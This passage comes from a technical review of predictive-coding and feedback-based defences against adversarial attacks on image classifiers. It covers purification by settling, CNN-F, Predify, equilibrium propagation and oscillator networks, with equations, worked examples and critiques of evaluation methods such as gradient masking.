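The scheme comes from neuroscience. Rao and Ballard, in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (1999), modelled the brain's visual areas as a hierarchy in which higher areas send predictions of activity to lower areas, and lower areas send back only the prediction errors. After training on natural images, the model's units resembled the simple cells of the visual cortex, which respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Some of the error-carrying units also showed endstopping, a behaviour seen in real cells, which respond to a short bar but almost stop responding when the bar gets longer. The model's units do this because a long bar is easier to predict from its surroundings, which leaves less error for them to carry.

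In machine learning the scheme becomes an energy to minimise. Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, writes $x^{(0)}$ for the image and $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(L)}$ for the layers of value units above it. Each layer predicts the one below through weights $W$ and a function $f$, and the error units hold the difference:

$$\hat x^{(l)}=f\big(W^{(l)}x^{(l+1)}\big),\qquad \varepsilon^{(l)}=x^{(l)}-\hat x^{(l)},\qquad E=\tfrac12\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\lVert\varepsilon^{(l)}\rVert^2 .$$

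The value units then move downhill on this energy. With $a^{(l)}=W^{(l)}x^{(l+1)}$ and step size $\eta$, one step for layer $l$ is

$$x^{(l)}\leftarrow x^{(l)}-\eta\Big(\varepsilon^{(l)}-W^{(l-1)\top}\big(f'(a^{(l-1)})\odot\varepsilon^{(l-1)}\big)\Big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The term $\varepsilon^{(l)}$ draws the layer towards what the layer above predicts for it. The other term draws it towards values that would have predicted the layer below more accurately. The layer settles where the two pulls balance. Training then adjusts the weights slightly, to lower the energy further at the settled state, and moves on to the next image.

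Most work on predictive coding keeps the input clamped throughout. *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (2026), for example, fixes the input layer both when the network settles and when it learns. The layers above adapt to the image and the image itself never changes, so such a network purifies nothing. If someone releases the image, it follows the same rule with one term missing, because no layer lies below it:

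$$x^{(0)}\leftarrow x^{(0)}-\eta\,\varepsilon^{(0)} .$$

Predictive coding purifies an image by repeatedly moving it towards the network's prediction of it while the layers above keep adjusting.

The direction of prediction also matters. In many predictive coding classifiers, predictions run from the image towards the label, with each layer predicting the next one up. With the image clamped and the label free, such a network can bring every error to zero by setting each layer in turn, up to the label, to exactly what the layer below predicts. This is the forward pass of an ordinary classifier. *PotentialEP* (2026) gives this argument by induction. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) uses it at test time by starting the network from a forward pass, where the energy is already zero. No error remains to act on the image, so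 releasing the image would leave it, and any adversarial perturbation in it, unchanged.

A network with downward predictions may also change little as it settles. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax in Discriminative Predictive Coding* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network with these predictions and a convolutional encoder that supplies the starting values. After training, the encoder's output is so close to the energy minimum that settling at test time, with the image clamped, has almost no effect.

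In *Making Predictive Coding Networks Generative*, Orchard and Sun (2019) found a related problem with networks trained to predict labels from images. When they clamped the class and let the input relax, they typically got a picture that resembled nothing in the training set, because many inputs lead to the same label and the energy does not distinguish between them. Adding decay, a steady pull towards zero, selects the input with the smallest $L_2$ norm. They proved that for linear networks this input matches the training images, and on MNIST decay greatly improved the pictures. Without decay, a purifier of this type would leave in place any change that didn't disturb its label prediction.

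A purifier should therefore use predictions that run from label to image, although these make classification harder. Such a network generates an image from a label in one pass, but to label an image it must run the generation backwards, which *Preventing Deterioration of Classification Accuracy in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) describes as a difficult inversion task. The survey *Predictive Coding* (2022) shows networks of this type reconstructing and denoising MNIST digits, so a purifier could model images fairly well and still classify them poorly.

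### Settling twice

Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *How Predictive Coding Rescues Feed-Forward Networks on Adversarial Attacks*, placed a predictive coding network in front of an ordinary classifier. Their error units do not jump to the current prediction error but follow it with a delay. Let $v_i$ be the value units of layer $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ its error units. The weights $M_i$ carry predictions down and $W_i$ carry corrections up. With the matrices arranged so that their shapes fit, the dynamics are

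$$\tau\dot\varepsilon_i=v_i-M_i\,\sigma(v_{i+1})-b_i-\xi\varepsilon_i,$$

$$\tau\dot v_i=-\varepsilon_i+\sigma'(v_i)\odot\big(W_{i-1}\varepsilon_{i-1}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, $b_i$ a constant offset, $\xi$ a decay rate and $\tau$ a time constant. When an error unit comes to rest, it equals the prediction error divided by $\xi$. The energy is $E=\tfrac{\xi}{2}\sum_i\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert^2$, which for $\xi=1$ and settled error units is Stenlund's half-sum of squared errors.

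During training both ends are clamped, the image at the bottom and its label at the top. The layers between them settle, and the weights change more slowly, by

$$\gamma\dot M_i=\varepsilon_i\,\sigma(v_{i+1})^{\top},\qquad \gamma\dot W_i=\sigma(v_{i+1})\,\varepsilon_i^{\top},\qquad \gamma>\tau .$$

The updates to $W_i$ and $M_i$ are transposes of each other, so if $W_i$ starts as the transpose of $M_i$, it remains so, and the corrections point down the slope of the energy. If $W_i$ starts out different from the transpose of $M_i$, the difference persists and the corrections are not guaranteed to lower the energy.

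After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network processes an attacked image in two runs. In the clamped run, the image stays unchanged while the rest of the network settles, and the top layer then gives the purifier's own label. The unclamped run starts from that settled state and lets the image settle along with the rest of the network. The classifier receives the resulting image.

In a full unclamped run, the image follows $\tau\dot v_0=-\varepsilon_0$, so it stops changing only when $\varepsilon_0=0$. Layer 1 then stops changing only when $\varepsilon_1=0$, and the same holds for each layer above. If the top layer is free too, every error and the total energy end at exactly zero. The final image is then one the network would generate from its own top layer.

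Every picture that the network can generate has zero energy, so these pictures form a continuous surface of minima, like the ring in the previous section's circle example. If the top layer holds ten class units, ten numbers determine the whole picture. Handwritten digits vary in more ways than ten numbers can describe, so a clean test digit will usually lie off the surface and the purifier will alter it too. How much of the original survives depends on how long the purifier runs.

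### A linear example

Take an image of two pixels, $(x_1,x_2)$, and one latent unit $v$ that predicts the image $(v,0)$. The network can express any brightness in the first pixel and expects the second to be dark. Its energy is

$$E=\tfrac12(x_1-v)^2+\tfrac12x_2^2 .$$

The clean image is $(2,0)$, which $v=2$ reproduces exactly. An attacker changes it to $(2.3,\,0.5)$, a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of 0.583. In the clamped run, $v$ settles at 2.3, which leaves an error of 0.5 in the second pixel and an energy of 0.125. In the unclamped run, the first pixel already matches its prediction, so it doesn't change. Each descent step of size 0.5 halves the second pixel, taking it through 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 towards zero. The image ends at $(2.3,\,0)$, so descent has removed the 0.5 change to the second pixel, which the network cannot reproduce, but not the 0.3 change to the first, which it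 can.

The clamped run preserves the content of the picture. If $v$ had started the unclamped run at 0, the first pixel and the latent unit would have moved towards each other at equal speed and met at 1.15. The purified image would then lie 0.85 from the original, farther than the attacked image. But because the clamped run fits the description to the attacked image, it also preserves the expressible part of the perturbation.

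To see where an informed attacker would aim, suppose the classifier is right whenever $x_1+x_2<2.5$.

| Input | Size of the change | Classifier alone | Purified image | Classifier after purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.26, 0.26) | 0.368 | wrong (2.52) | (2.26, 0) | right (2.26) |
| (2.3, 0.5) | 0.583 | wrong (2.8) | (2.3, 0) | right (2.3) |
| (2.55, 0) | 0.550 | wrong (2.55) | (2.55, 0) | wrong (2.55) |

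The change in the last row is smaller than the one above it, but the network removes none of it because it lies entirely along the direction the network can express. The smallest change that fools the classifier alone is just over 0.354, split equally between the pixels, while the smallest that fools the whole system is just over 0.5, all in the first pixel.

The same calculation holds for any linear purifier of this kind, which is a projection $P$ onto the images that the network can express. If the classifier has weights $w$ and the clean image has a margin $d$, the change needed to flip the classifier's decision rises from $d/\lVert w\rVert$ to $d/\lVert Pw\rVert$. The gain is large when the classifier relies on directions in which real images hardly vary, and small when it relies on the directions that the purifier models. Testing with random noise makes the purifier look far more effective.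 If ten latent units describe an image of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, the projection leaves about 11 per cent of the length of a random perturbation, but all of a perturbation that an attacker has placed inside the ten expressible directions.

The example also shows how a weak adaptive attack can mislead an evaluator. BPDA with the identity standing in for the purifier follows the classifier's own gradient, $(1,1)$, so it changes both pixels equally, even though the purifier resets one of them. With a limit of 0.583 it reaches only $(2.412,\,0.412)$, which the purifier turns into $(2.412,\,0)$, and the label stays correct. An attacker who differentiates through the purifier gets the direction $(1,0)$ and succeeds well within the same limit.

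Because Ganjidoost and Orchard's error units respond with a delay, the second pixel overshoots zero when $\xi=1$, reaching about $-0.15$ before it comes back, as a weight on a spring would. Their energy falls to zero at the turning point, then rises again for a while. It descends steadily only when the decay is strong enough or the error units are much faster than the value units, so the stopping time can affect the result.

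### The experiments on digits and photographs

Ganjidoost and Orchard began with MNIST, where the purifier labelled 76.82 per cent of the digits correctly. The classifiers it was meant to protect were far more accurate, at 92.8 per cent for the fully connected one and 96.94 per cent for the convolutional one. They took digits that the purifier had labelled correctly and used a gradient-based attack on the classifier to push each digit towards each of the nine wrong labels in turn. They kept only the attempts that fooled the classifier, which numbered 13,658 for the fully connected one.

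In the clamped run, the purifier labelled 76 per cent of these images correctly. The fully connected classifier labelled none of them correctly before the unclamped run and 83 per cent after it. On the separate set of attacks for the convolutional classifier, the purifier failed on 26 per cent of the images, and the classifier failed on only 5 per cent after purification. The network's energy fell over one second of simulated time.

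In a longer study the same year, the two researchers added CIFAR-10 and compared four attacks: FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. The best results came against Carlini-Wagner. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset and classifier | Misclassified before purification (%) | Misclassified after purification (%) | Share of errors removed (%) |
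|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 79.91 | 15.42 | 80.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 73.95 | 11.60 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 73.03 | 37.99 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 99.96 | 17.48 | 82.5 |

The study's main result is that robustness improved by about 82 per cent on MNIST and 65 per cent on CIFAR-10. These figures appear to be averages of the last column, since the two MNIST rows average 82.5 and the two CIFAR-10 rows 65.2. If so, they are relative reductions in error, not accuracies, and they cover only the Carlini-Wagner attack. The researchers concede that the gains against FGSM, BIM and PGD were much weaker. This is a serious gap because FGSM is the easiest of the four attacks to defend against by other means. In their earlier study, Ganjidoost and Orchard reported an accuracy of about 94 per cent for an MNIST classifier trained on attacked images.

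The limits on perturbation size for FGSM, BIM and PGD are also hard to interpret. The longer study gives values of $\varepsilon$ without making clear whether pixels range from 0 to 1 or follow some other scale. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same $\varepsilon$ would mean a perturbation 255 times smaller, so these results can't be compared with those at the usual limit of 8/255.

Both studies computed their attacks against the classifier alone, so the results do not cover an attacker who knows about the purifier. Nothing in the equations makes an adaptive attack unusually difficult, because they contain no noise and, with a smooth activation function, an attacker could differentiate through both runs.

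### Why the label comes back

Ganjidoost and Orchard's explanation resembles the attractor account. In their account, an attack moves the image away from a local minimum of the energy, and the dynamics lower the energy again until the image reaches an equilibrium that fits what the network has learned. The most natural reading is that a perturbed 7 becomes a typical 7 again because the purifier still recognises it as a 7.

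The purifier's own labels are evidence against that reading. On CIFAR-10 it classified only 22.59 per cent of the images correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The Carlini-Wagner results in the table come from images that it got right. If the reading were correct, purification would have pulled the images that it got wrong towards the wrong class, and the classifier would have recovered less often on them. The convolutional classifier recovered more often on those images, with 8.00 per cent of errors left against 17.48 per cent. The MNIST figures are further evidence against the reading. In the convolutional case, the purifier mislabelled 26 per cent of the attacked digits and the classifier mislabelled only 5 per cent after purification, so the classifier was right where the purifier was wrong on at least 21 per cent of them.

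The CIFAR-10 result fits the account in the linear example rather well. There, the purifier projects the image onto what it can express and need not know the class. An image that the purifier predicts badly produces larger errors, which change the image more. But projection should work about equally well for small and large perturbations. In the example, the second pixel returns to zero whether the attacker set it to 0.5 or to 5. A full projection would also have removed the perturbations of FGSM, BIM and PGD if they had lain mostly in directions the network can't express. So either much of each perturbation was expressible, or the unclamped run removed only part of what was not.

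A simpler explanation, less favourable to the method, also accounts for this pattern. The basic Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across the classifier's boundary, while FGSM, BIM and PGD use as much of the permitted perturbation size as they can and usually end up farther inside the wrong class. A small change in roughly the right direction would therefore undo many Carlini-Wagner attacks but few of the others. In the two-pixel example, darkening the image by 1 per cent turns $(2.26,\,0.26)$ into about $(2.237,\,0.257)$. The sum falls from 2.52 to 2.495, and the classifier gives the right label again even though nearly all of the perturbation remains. The same darkening leaves $(2.3,\,0.5)$ misclassified, with a sum of 2.77, while the projection easily corrects it.

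The two researchers compared their purifier with a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Blur is a sensible control for whether the network does more than smooth the picture, but it is a poor stand-in for mild alterations in general. It moves the image in a direction fixed by the image's own edges, which may have little to do with the way back across the classifier's decision boundary. It also weakens the thin strokes and sharp outlines that a classifier needs, so it can fail even where it has removed the perturbation. To rule out the possibility that a mild alteration alone would restore the correct label, one would have to test alterations of the same size as the purifier's, such as random changes, and then raise the confidence setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack, which pushes the image further past the boundary. A purifier that really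 removes the perturbation should keep working as the setting rises, while one that only happens to move the image back across the boundary should soon fail.

Neither study includes such a test. The closest evidence comes from attacks that push images further past the decision boundary, and the weak results against them favour the nudge explanation. But in one example from the MNIST study, a perturbation turned a 0 that the classifier had recognised with probability 0.99 into a 3 with probability 0.87, well past the boundary, and the unclamped run still brought the label back to 0. So the purifier can do more than nudge, at least for some digits, though the published rates do not show how often it does.

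The evidence that purified images move closer to their originals is weaker than the evidence for the recovery rates. The longer study illustrates the claim with selected examples, comparing the direction of the purifier's change with the direction back to the clean image. These directions can be similar even when much of the perturbation remains. In the linear example, the purifier's change is $(0,\,-0.5)$ and the way back is $(-0.3,\,-0.5)$. The angle between them is only 31 degrees, with a cosine of 0.86, yet just over half the length of the perturbation remains. A change in a good direction can even move the image farther from the original if it is too long. Moving the second pixel by 1.1 in the same direction would leave the image 0.67 from the original, farther away than the attacked image was. Testing the claim therefore requires measuring the distance itself, as researchers have done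 for purifiers based on diffusion models.

### Larger networks and better descriptions

A purifier that recognises fewer than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images may perform poorly because its network is weak, and a stronger network might do better. Much of the recent work on predictive coding has tried to train stronger networks. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, describes deep predictive coding networks as practically untrainable until then, and introduces a way of scaling their weights that trains more than 100 layers on simple classification tasks. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) extends the training to CIFAR-100 and to ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. (In that paper, "PGD" refers to a rule for updating the network's state, not to the attack.) *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks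 for Image Recognition* (2026) still describes models inspired by predictive coding as limited to small-scale or specialised settings.

Part of the reason is the amount of computation that training requires. Pinchetti and colleagues say that about five settling steps per layer is usual. By their count, each weight update with $T$ settling steps takes $2T$ matrix multiplications in sequence, compared with $2L-1$ for ordinary backpropagation through $L$ layers. A five-layer network therefore needs about 50 multiplications per update, compared with 9 for backpropagation. Their better starting values make training up to five times faster on supervised tasks, but these networks predict from image to label, and in that direction the dynamics have nothing to correct at test time.

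This also affects the broader claim that predictive coding networks resist attacks without any purification step. Junteng Zheng and Orchard make this claim in an abstract listed in the University of Waterloo's *Papers accepted at Canada AI Conference* (2024), which reports robustness against several forms of attack. If a network predicts from image to label, its settled state is the same as a forward pass, so any robustness must come from its trained weights rather than from the settling. *Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (2025) does use feedback at test time, routing a network's output back to its input so that the network can correct itself over repeated passes. This improved robustness to noise on a synthetic image segmentation task, but the noise was not chosen by an attacker.

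According to Innocenti's analysis, the energy landscape on which the value units settle becomes more ill-conditioned, with some directions steep and others nearly flat, as the network gets wider and especially as it gets deeper. Descent is much slower in the flat directions. With a step size of 0.5, ten steps reduce an error to 0.1 per cent of its size where the curvature is 1, but only to 95 per cent where the curvature is 0.01. If the same holds once the image is released, a deeper purifier run for a practical number of steps will leave some inexpressible perturbations nearly intact, and an attacker who knows the network can look for them.

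A better model of images is not necessarily a better purifier, either. The purifier in the linear example removed the 0.5 only because it could not represent it. With a second latent unit that predicted along $(0,1)$, it would reproduce every two-pixel image perfectly and remove nothing. A useful network must be able to represent the differences between real photographs but not the changes that fool the classifier, and training on clean images enforces only the first requirement.

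## Feedback loops inside the classifier

A classifier can also correct itself without a separate purifier. In each pass, its higher layers send predictions back to its lower layers, the lower layers adjust, and the network recomputes the label from the adjusted values. Most networks of this kind hold the image fixed, so the passes change only the numbers the layers compute from it (its representation).

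Feedback inside the classifier is attractive mainly because training can tune the correction to the task. A separate purifier has to rebuild every pixel, including those that don't affect the label, and it may capture as little information about the classes as Ganjidoost and Orchard's did on CIFAR-10. Built-in feedback works with features that already support accurate labels.

In return, the defender needs access to the classifier's internals and usually has to retrain it. A defender who sees only the classifier's labels can put a purifier in front of it but can't add feedback to its layers, and anyone who replaces the classifier must build the feedback again. Because the image is clamped, there is also no purified image to compare with the original, so researchers have to check whether the representation has returned to its clean state.

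Classifiers with internal feedback face the same two kinds of attack. Attacking the label from the first pass, before any feedback has acted, corresponds to a classifier-only attack. An adaptive attack targets the final label, normally using a gradient through every pass.

### CNN-F: replacing features with generated ones

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, added a generative path to a convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier, which slides small filters across the picture. They call the result CNN-F. Its first few layers turn the image into a feature map $h$, and the remaining layers compute the class scores. The generative path then runs from the scores back down to a generated feature map $g$. Because ten scores can't determine a picture, the path also uses a set of on-off switches inferred from the activity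 of each layer. The network then moves its features part of the way towards the generated ones,

$$h\leftarrow h+\eta\,(g-h),$$

does the same in the layers above, and computes new scores. The feedback also changes how units respond. An ordinary unit passes on positive values and blocks negative ones. In CNN-F, a unit whose feedback is negative does the reverse, passing on the negative values with their sign flipped.

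In the simplest version, $h$ is the image itself, so CNN-F revises the image much as the unclamped predictive coding network does. Huang and colleagues trained this version on unperturbed pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. It withstood FGSM and 40-step PGD better than the same network without feedback. Training with more passes helped, and a network trained with five passes corrected more of its labels over successive passes, especially for large perturbations.

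However, these attacks targeted the first pass and did not account for the later passes that repaired the damage. Ganjidoost and Orchard tested their purifier under the same favourable condition. Huang and colleagues chose the first-pass attack because it did more damage than their attack through all passes. The appendix to *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* gives two reasons why the attack through all passes was weaker: the switching units have no usable derivative, so the attack needs an approximation, and unrolling the passes makes the network several times deeper.

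Both reasons describe gradient masking. The most damaging perturbation for the final label is by definition at least as damaging as one found by attacking the first pass, so if an attack through all passes does less damage, it has missed stronger perturbations. The table shows how large this shortfall can be on CIFAR-10. It gives the accuracy at 8/255 of three versions of CNN-F, all trained on attacked images. They differ in how many blocks of layers come before the feedback loop, and the first row has the most layers inside the loop. SPSA is an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network with small random changes.

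| Blocks before the loop | PGD on the first pass (%) | PGD through all passes (%) | SPSA through all passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46.03 | 60.48 | 64.14 |
| 4 | 47.97 | 56.40 | 58.75 |
| 5 | 48.90 | 49.35 | 51.46 |

With more layers in the loop, the network appears more robust to the end-to-end attack, which goes through all passes, but is less robust to the simpler attack. An evaluator who ran only end-to-end attacks would have picked the weakest of the three versions as the best. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender might prefer such a version if the attacker can't see the intermediate outputs, but an attacker who has the weights can compute the first pass.

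The main CIFAR-10 result for CNN-F uses the version in the last row. A network without feedback, also trained on attacked images, scored 42.31 per cent under PGD, and CNN-F scored 48.90 per cent under the most effective of five attacks. Both had clean accuracy of about 79 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, the scores were 77.09 and 78.34 per cent respectively. Each CNN-F score is its lowest average accuracy under any single attack. Counting an image as correct only if CNN-F classified it correctly under every attack would give the same score or a lower one.

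The feedback may not have produced the 6.6-point gain. CNN-F's training included a term that standard adversarial training lacks, which pulled the features generated from an attacked image towards those of the clean image. The loop itself changed little, since with two passes and $\eta=0.1$ the original feature map still makes up 81 per cent of the final one. Training the plain network with a similar term would separate the two effects.

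### Predify: adding feedback to a finished classifier

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, kept the classifier's own weights and added feedback to them. They split two networks already trained on ImageNet photographs, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, into five and eight stages. For each stage they trained a decoder to reconstruct the activity of the stage below, using clean images and no labels. If $e_n$ is the activity of stage $n$, $d_n$ the prediction of it from the stage above, and $\epsilon_{n-1}$ the squared error in predicting the stage below, each pass computes

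$$e_n\leftarrow \beta\,W_n e_{n-1}+\lambda\,d_n+(1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n-\alpha\nabla\epsilon_{n-1}.$$

The $\beta$ term is the classifier's normal input from below, and the third term keeps part of the old value. The $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ terms are the two predictive coding updates, the first from the stage above and the second from the error in the stage below. The image stays fixed. Before the first pass, the network is identical to the original classifier.

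The coefficients limit how much of a perturbation the feedback can remove. Take a single feature, leave out the small error term, and suppose the input from below is $u$ and the prediction from above stays at $d$. The feature settles at

$$\frac{\beta u+\lambda d}{\beta+\lambda}.$$

With the initial settings, $\beta=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a perturbation of $u$ keeps eight ninths of its size. Four such stages in a row would leave 62 per cent of it if they otherwise passed it on unchanged. Even this reduction assumes that the higher stages still predict the clean values, although they too receive the perturbed image.

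The measured effect of feedback on accuracy under random noise is correspondingly modest. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, before feedback and after 15 passes.

| $\sigma$ | VGG16, before (%) | VGG16, after (%) | EfficientNetB0, before (%) | EfficientNetB0, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63 | 71.47 | 77.29 | 75.35 |
| 0.5 | 35.61 | 38.59 | 57.66 | 56.24 |
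| 0.75 | 16.69 | 18.46 | 37.11 | 41.05 |
| 1.0 | 5.59 | 7.05 | 17.03 | 23.59 |

More passes thus helped EfficientNetB0 under heavy noise but reduced its accuracy on clean and moderately noisy images. Choksi and colleagues also found that the representations of noisy images moved closer to those of the clean originals in every stage. The reconstructed images hardly changed. At $\sigma=1$, their mean squared distance from the clean image fell from 0.898 to 0.842 for VGG16 and from 0.486 to 0.482 for EfficientNetB0.

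For the adversarial tests, Choksi and colleagues took 1,000 images that the network labelled correctly at every pass and attacked each one, using the same wrong label as the target throughout. They used BIM and a randomly started PGD. For EfficientNetB0 they also used HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the network's decisions, on 100 images. On average, the attacks succeeded less often as the number of passes grew, with some reversals. Choksi and colleagues describe the change in the perturbation size needed as slight and concede that the networks remain far from the best defences. Requiring one particular wrong label also makes the attacker's task harder, since any of ImageNet's other 998 wrong labels would reduce accuracy as much.

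The test appears to have used a separate attack for each number of passes, which would be the right procedure. But in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) object that tests of Predify covered very few passes, which could make the results misleading. They did not attack Predify themselves, so they identified a gap in the evidence but did not show that the defence fails.

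The coefficients are also hard to set in practice. With the initial settings, feedback reduced errors under four kinds of added noise, but it did not improve the average over 19 kinds of corruption until Choksi and colleagues tuned the coefficients. In related work on ResNets, another family of networks, it was hard to find one setting that suited every kind of noise. A defender can't tune the feedback in advance to an attacker's perturbation.

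Choksi and colleagues also re-examined Wen and colleagues' earlier predictive coding classifier, whose accuracy had seemed to climb from 60 to over 70 per cent with more passes. The figures came from seven networks, each trained for a different number of passes and tested only at that number. A single network trained for the full number performed poorly until its last pass. With better tuning and added normalisation layers, the network did as well without feedback as with it. Rising accuracy across passes is evidence of correction only if it occurs within one network, and a gain over a feedforward network is convincing only if that network is equally well tuned.

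### Settling to an equilibrium

CNN-F and Predify run for a handful of passes, while networks trained by equilibrium propagation run until their state stops changing. Scellier and Bengio introduced this training method in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016). The networks derive from Hopfield's network, and connections between neighbouring layers carry signals both ways. Training compares two settled states. In the free phase the network settles on its own, and in the nudged phase a weak extra force pulls the output towards the correct label. The weights then change so that the free state moves towards the nudged one. The input stays fixed in both phases, as *Harnessing uncertainty when learning through Equilibrium Propagation in neural networks* (2025) describes.

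Mansingh and colleagues tested whether such networks resist attacks. Their function $\Phi(x,s)$ adds up the agreement between neighbouring layers, given the image $x$ and the state $s$ of all the layers above it. Each pass sets

$$s\leftarrow\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial s}(x,s).$$

Each update is a descent step of size 1 on the energy $E(s)=\tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2-\Phi(x,s)$, so the state comes to rest where the gradient of $E$ with respect to $s$ is zero. The hypothesis is that a slightly perturbed image leads to the same resting state as the original. However, the perturbation stays fixed in the input $x$, so it changes $E$ and usually moves the resting state. The predicted label stays the same only if the state doesn't move too far, which depends on the trained weights.

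Deep equilibrium models, which compute the fixed point of a single layer, give reason for doubt. Researchers expected them to be robust for the same reason, but Mansingh and colleagues report that they have needed adversarial training or other additions.

The tests used networks with four convolutional layers. The attacks were 20-step PGD, with exact gradients through the passes, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes the gradient-free random search Square Attack. Adversarial training used $L_2$ perturbations of up to 0.5 or 1.0. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

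| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD, $L_2$ 0.49 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, 3/255 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, Square, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 15 | 67 | 15 | 7 | 12 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 88 | 44 | 64 | 27 | 6 | 24 |
| Adversarially trained, 0.5 | 82 | 71 | 62 | 51 | 17 | 32 |
| Adversarially trained, 1.0 | 74 | 72 | 56 | 51 | 26 | 38 |

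Equilibrium propagation clearly helped against small perturbations, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the advantage was gone at the usual limit of 8/255. Mansingh and colleagues call the robustness comparable to that of adversarially trained networks. This fits their averages over all attacks and strengths (0.58 compared with 0.60 and 0.61 on CIFAR-10), but not the individual results under PGD and AutoAttack.

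The study's CIFAR-10 results for AutoAttack are doubtful. The equilibrium network's four accuracies (86, 63, 44 and 15 per cent) are identical to those for PGD, although the two attacks use different measures of perturbation size, so one row may be a copying error. This matters because the study cites the similarity of the two results as evidence against gradient masking. The adversarially trained networks also score higher under the weakest attacks than on clean images (79 against 74 per cent in one case). By definition, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker may leave the image unchanged.

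The other evidence against masking is better. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack did far more damage than Square Attack alone, so the gradients were evidently useful. Mansingh and colleagues also varied the number of passes through which they computed the PGD attack. The attack grew stronger with more passes, the opposite of what happened with CNN-F, and levelled off at 60 to 70. This result supports their complaint about tests with few passes and makes the gains at small perturbation sizes fairly credible. No independent group appears to have published an attack on these networks or on CNN-F.

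For clean images, accuracy rises with the number of passes until the network settles, but this is weak evidence that the network corrects errors. During the first three passes, the signal from the image has not yet reached the last layer, so the network's predictions are no better than guesses.

### Oscillators that pull each other into line

The highest figures for built-in dynamics come from a different kind of unit. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced ordinary units with oscillators, each a vector $x_i$ of length 1 that can rotate. The design, known as AKOrN, borrows from the Kuramoto model in physics, which describes how coupled oscillators fall into step. Each pass computes

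$$\Delta x_i=\Omega_i x_i+\operatorname{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i+\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big),\qquad x_i\leftarrow\frac{x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i}{\lVert x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i\rVert}.$$

Here $\Omega_i$ sets the oscillator's own rotation, $c_i$ is a constant drive computed from the image or the previous layer, and $J_{ij}$ sets how strongly oscillator $j$ pulls on oscillator $i$. The projection keeps only the part of the pull that rotates the vector. After several passes, a readout computes the next layer's drive from the oscillators.

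With symmetric connections and suitable rotations, the dynamics lower the energy

$$E=-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}x_i^{\top}J_{ij}x_j-\sum_i c_i^{\top}x_i .$$

Miyato and colleagues dropped the symmetry because the networks performed better without it. They found that the energy still fell fairly steadily, though nothing guarantees this.

They reported improved adversarial robustness, which a second group, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), has since measured on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Because AKOrN's oscillators start in random states, they used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with EOT over 20 runs. AKOrN kept 64.98 per cent accuracy under attack without training on attacked images. When Habibi and colleagues first trained it to predict one altered view of an image from another, its accuracy under attack rose to 76.63 per cent. An ordinary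 ResNet given the same pretraining had almost no robustness. Their AKOrN network has three layers with three passes each, so the attack has only nine updates to differentiate through.

These figures are far above those for equilibrium propagation, and the explanation offered for them is incomplete. Habibi and colleagues suggest that when a perturbation affects only some oscillators, their neighbours pull them back. For example, an attack might turn one oscillator's drive, of length 1, from 0 to 90 degrees while four neighbours stay at 0 degrees and each pull with strength 0.5. If the oscillator has no rotation of its own, it settles at about 27 degrees, so the neighbours undo most of the change. But an $L_\infty$ attack can alter every pixel at once. If it also turns the neighbours' drives to 90 degrees, no oscillator is left at 0 degrees to pull the others back, and all five settle at 90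 degrees.

The robustness also depends sharply on the number of dimensions in each oscillator. It appears with two and largely disappears with four, although clean accuracy improves. Habibi and colleagues take this to mean that robustness requires particular dynamical constraints. It could also mean that two-dimensional oscillators give the attack poorer gradients, and earlier work makes this hard to dismiss. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) used another type of oscillating unit in a spiking network and argued that the units resisted attacks because their gradients were so steep that the attacks became unstable. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) examined classifiers that label an image from the parameters of a small network fitted to it. The fitting loop weakened the attacker's gradient, and when a BPDA attack got around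 this, accuracy fell to 9 per cent in one MNIST test.

Habibi and colleagues recognised the risk and added tests with Square Attack, perturbations transferred from a ResNet-50, and PGD with up to 100 steps and five restarts. They also tested versions with fixed starting states, for which a single run gives the exact gradient. These checks go well beyond those for CNN-F or Predify, but the group that ran them is also developing the architecture. The study appeared in September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to try to break the defence.

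## Sampling from a learned energy: Langevin purification

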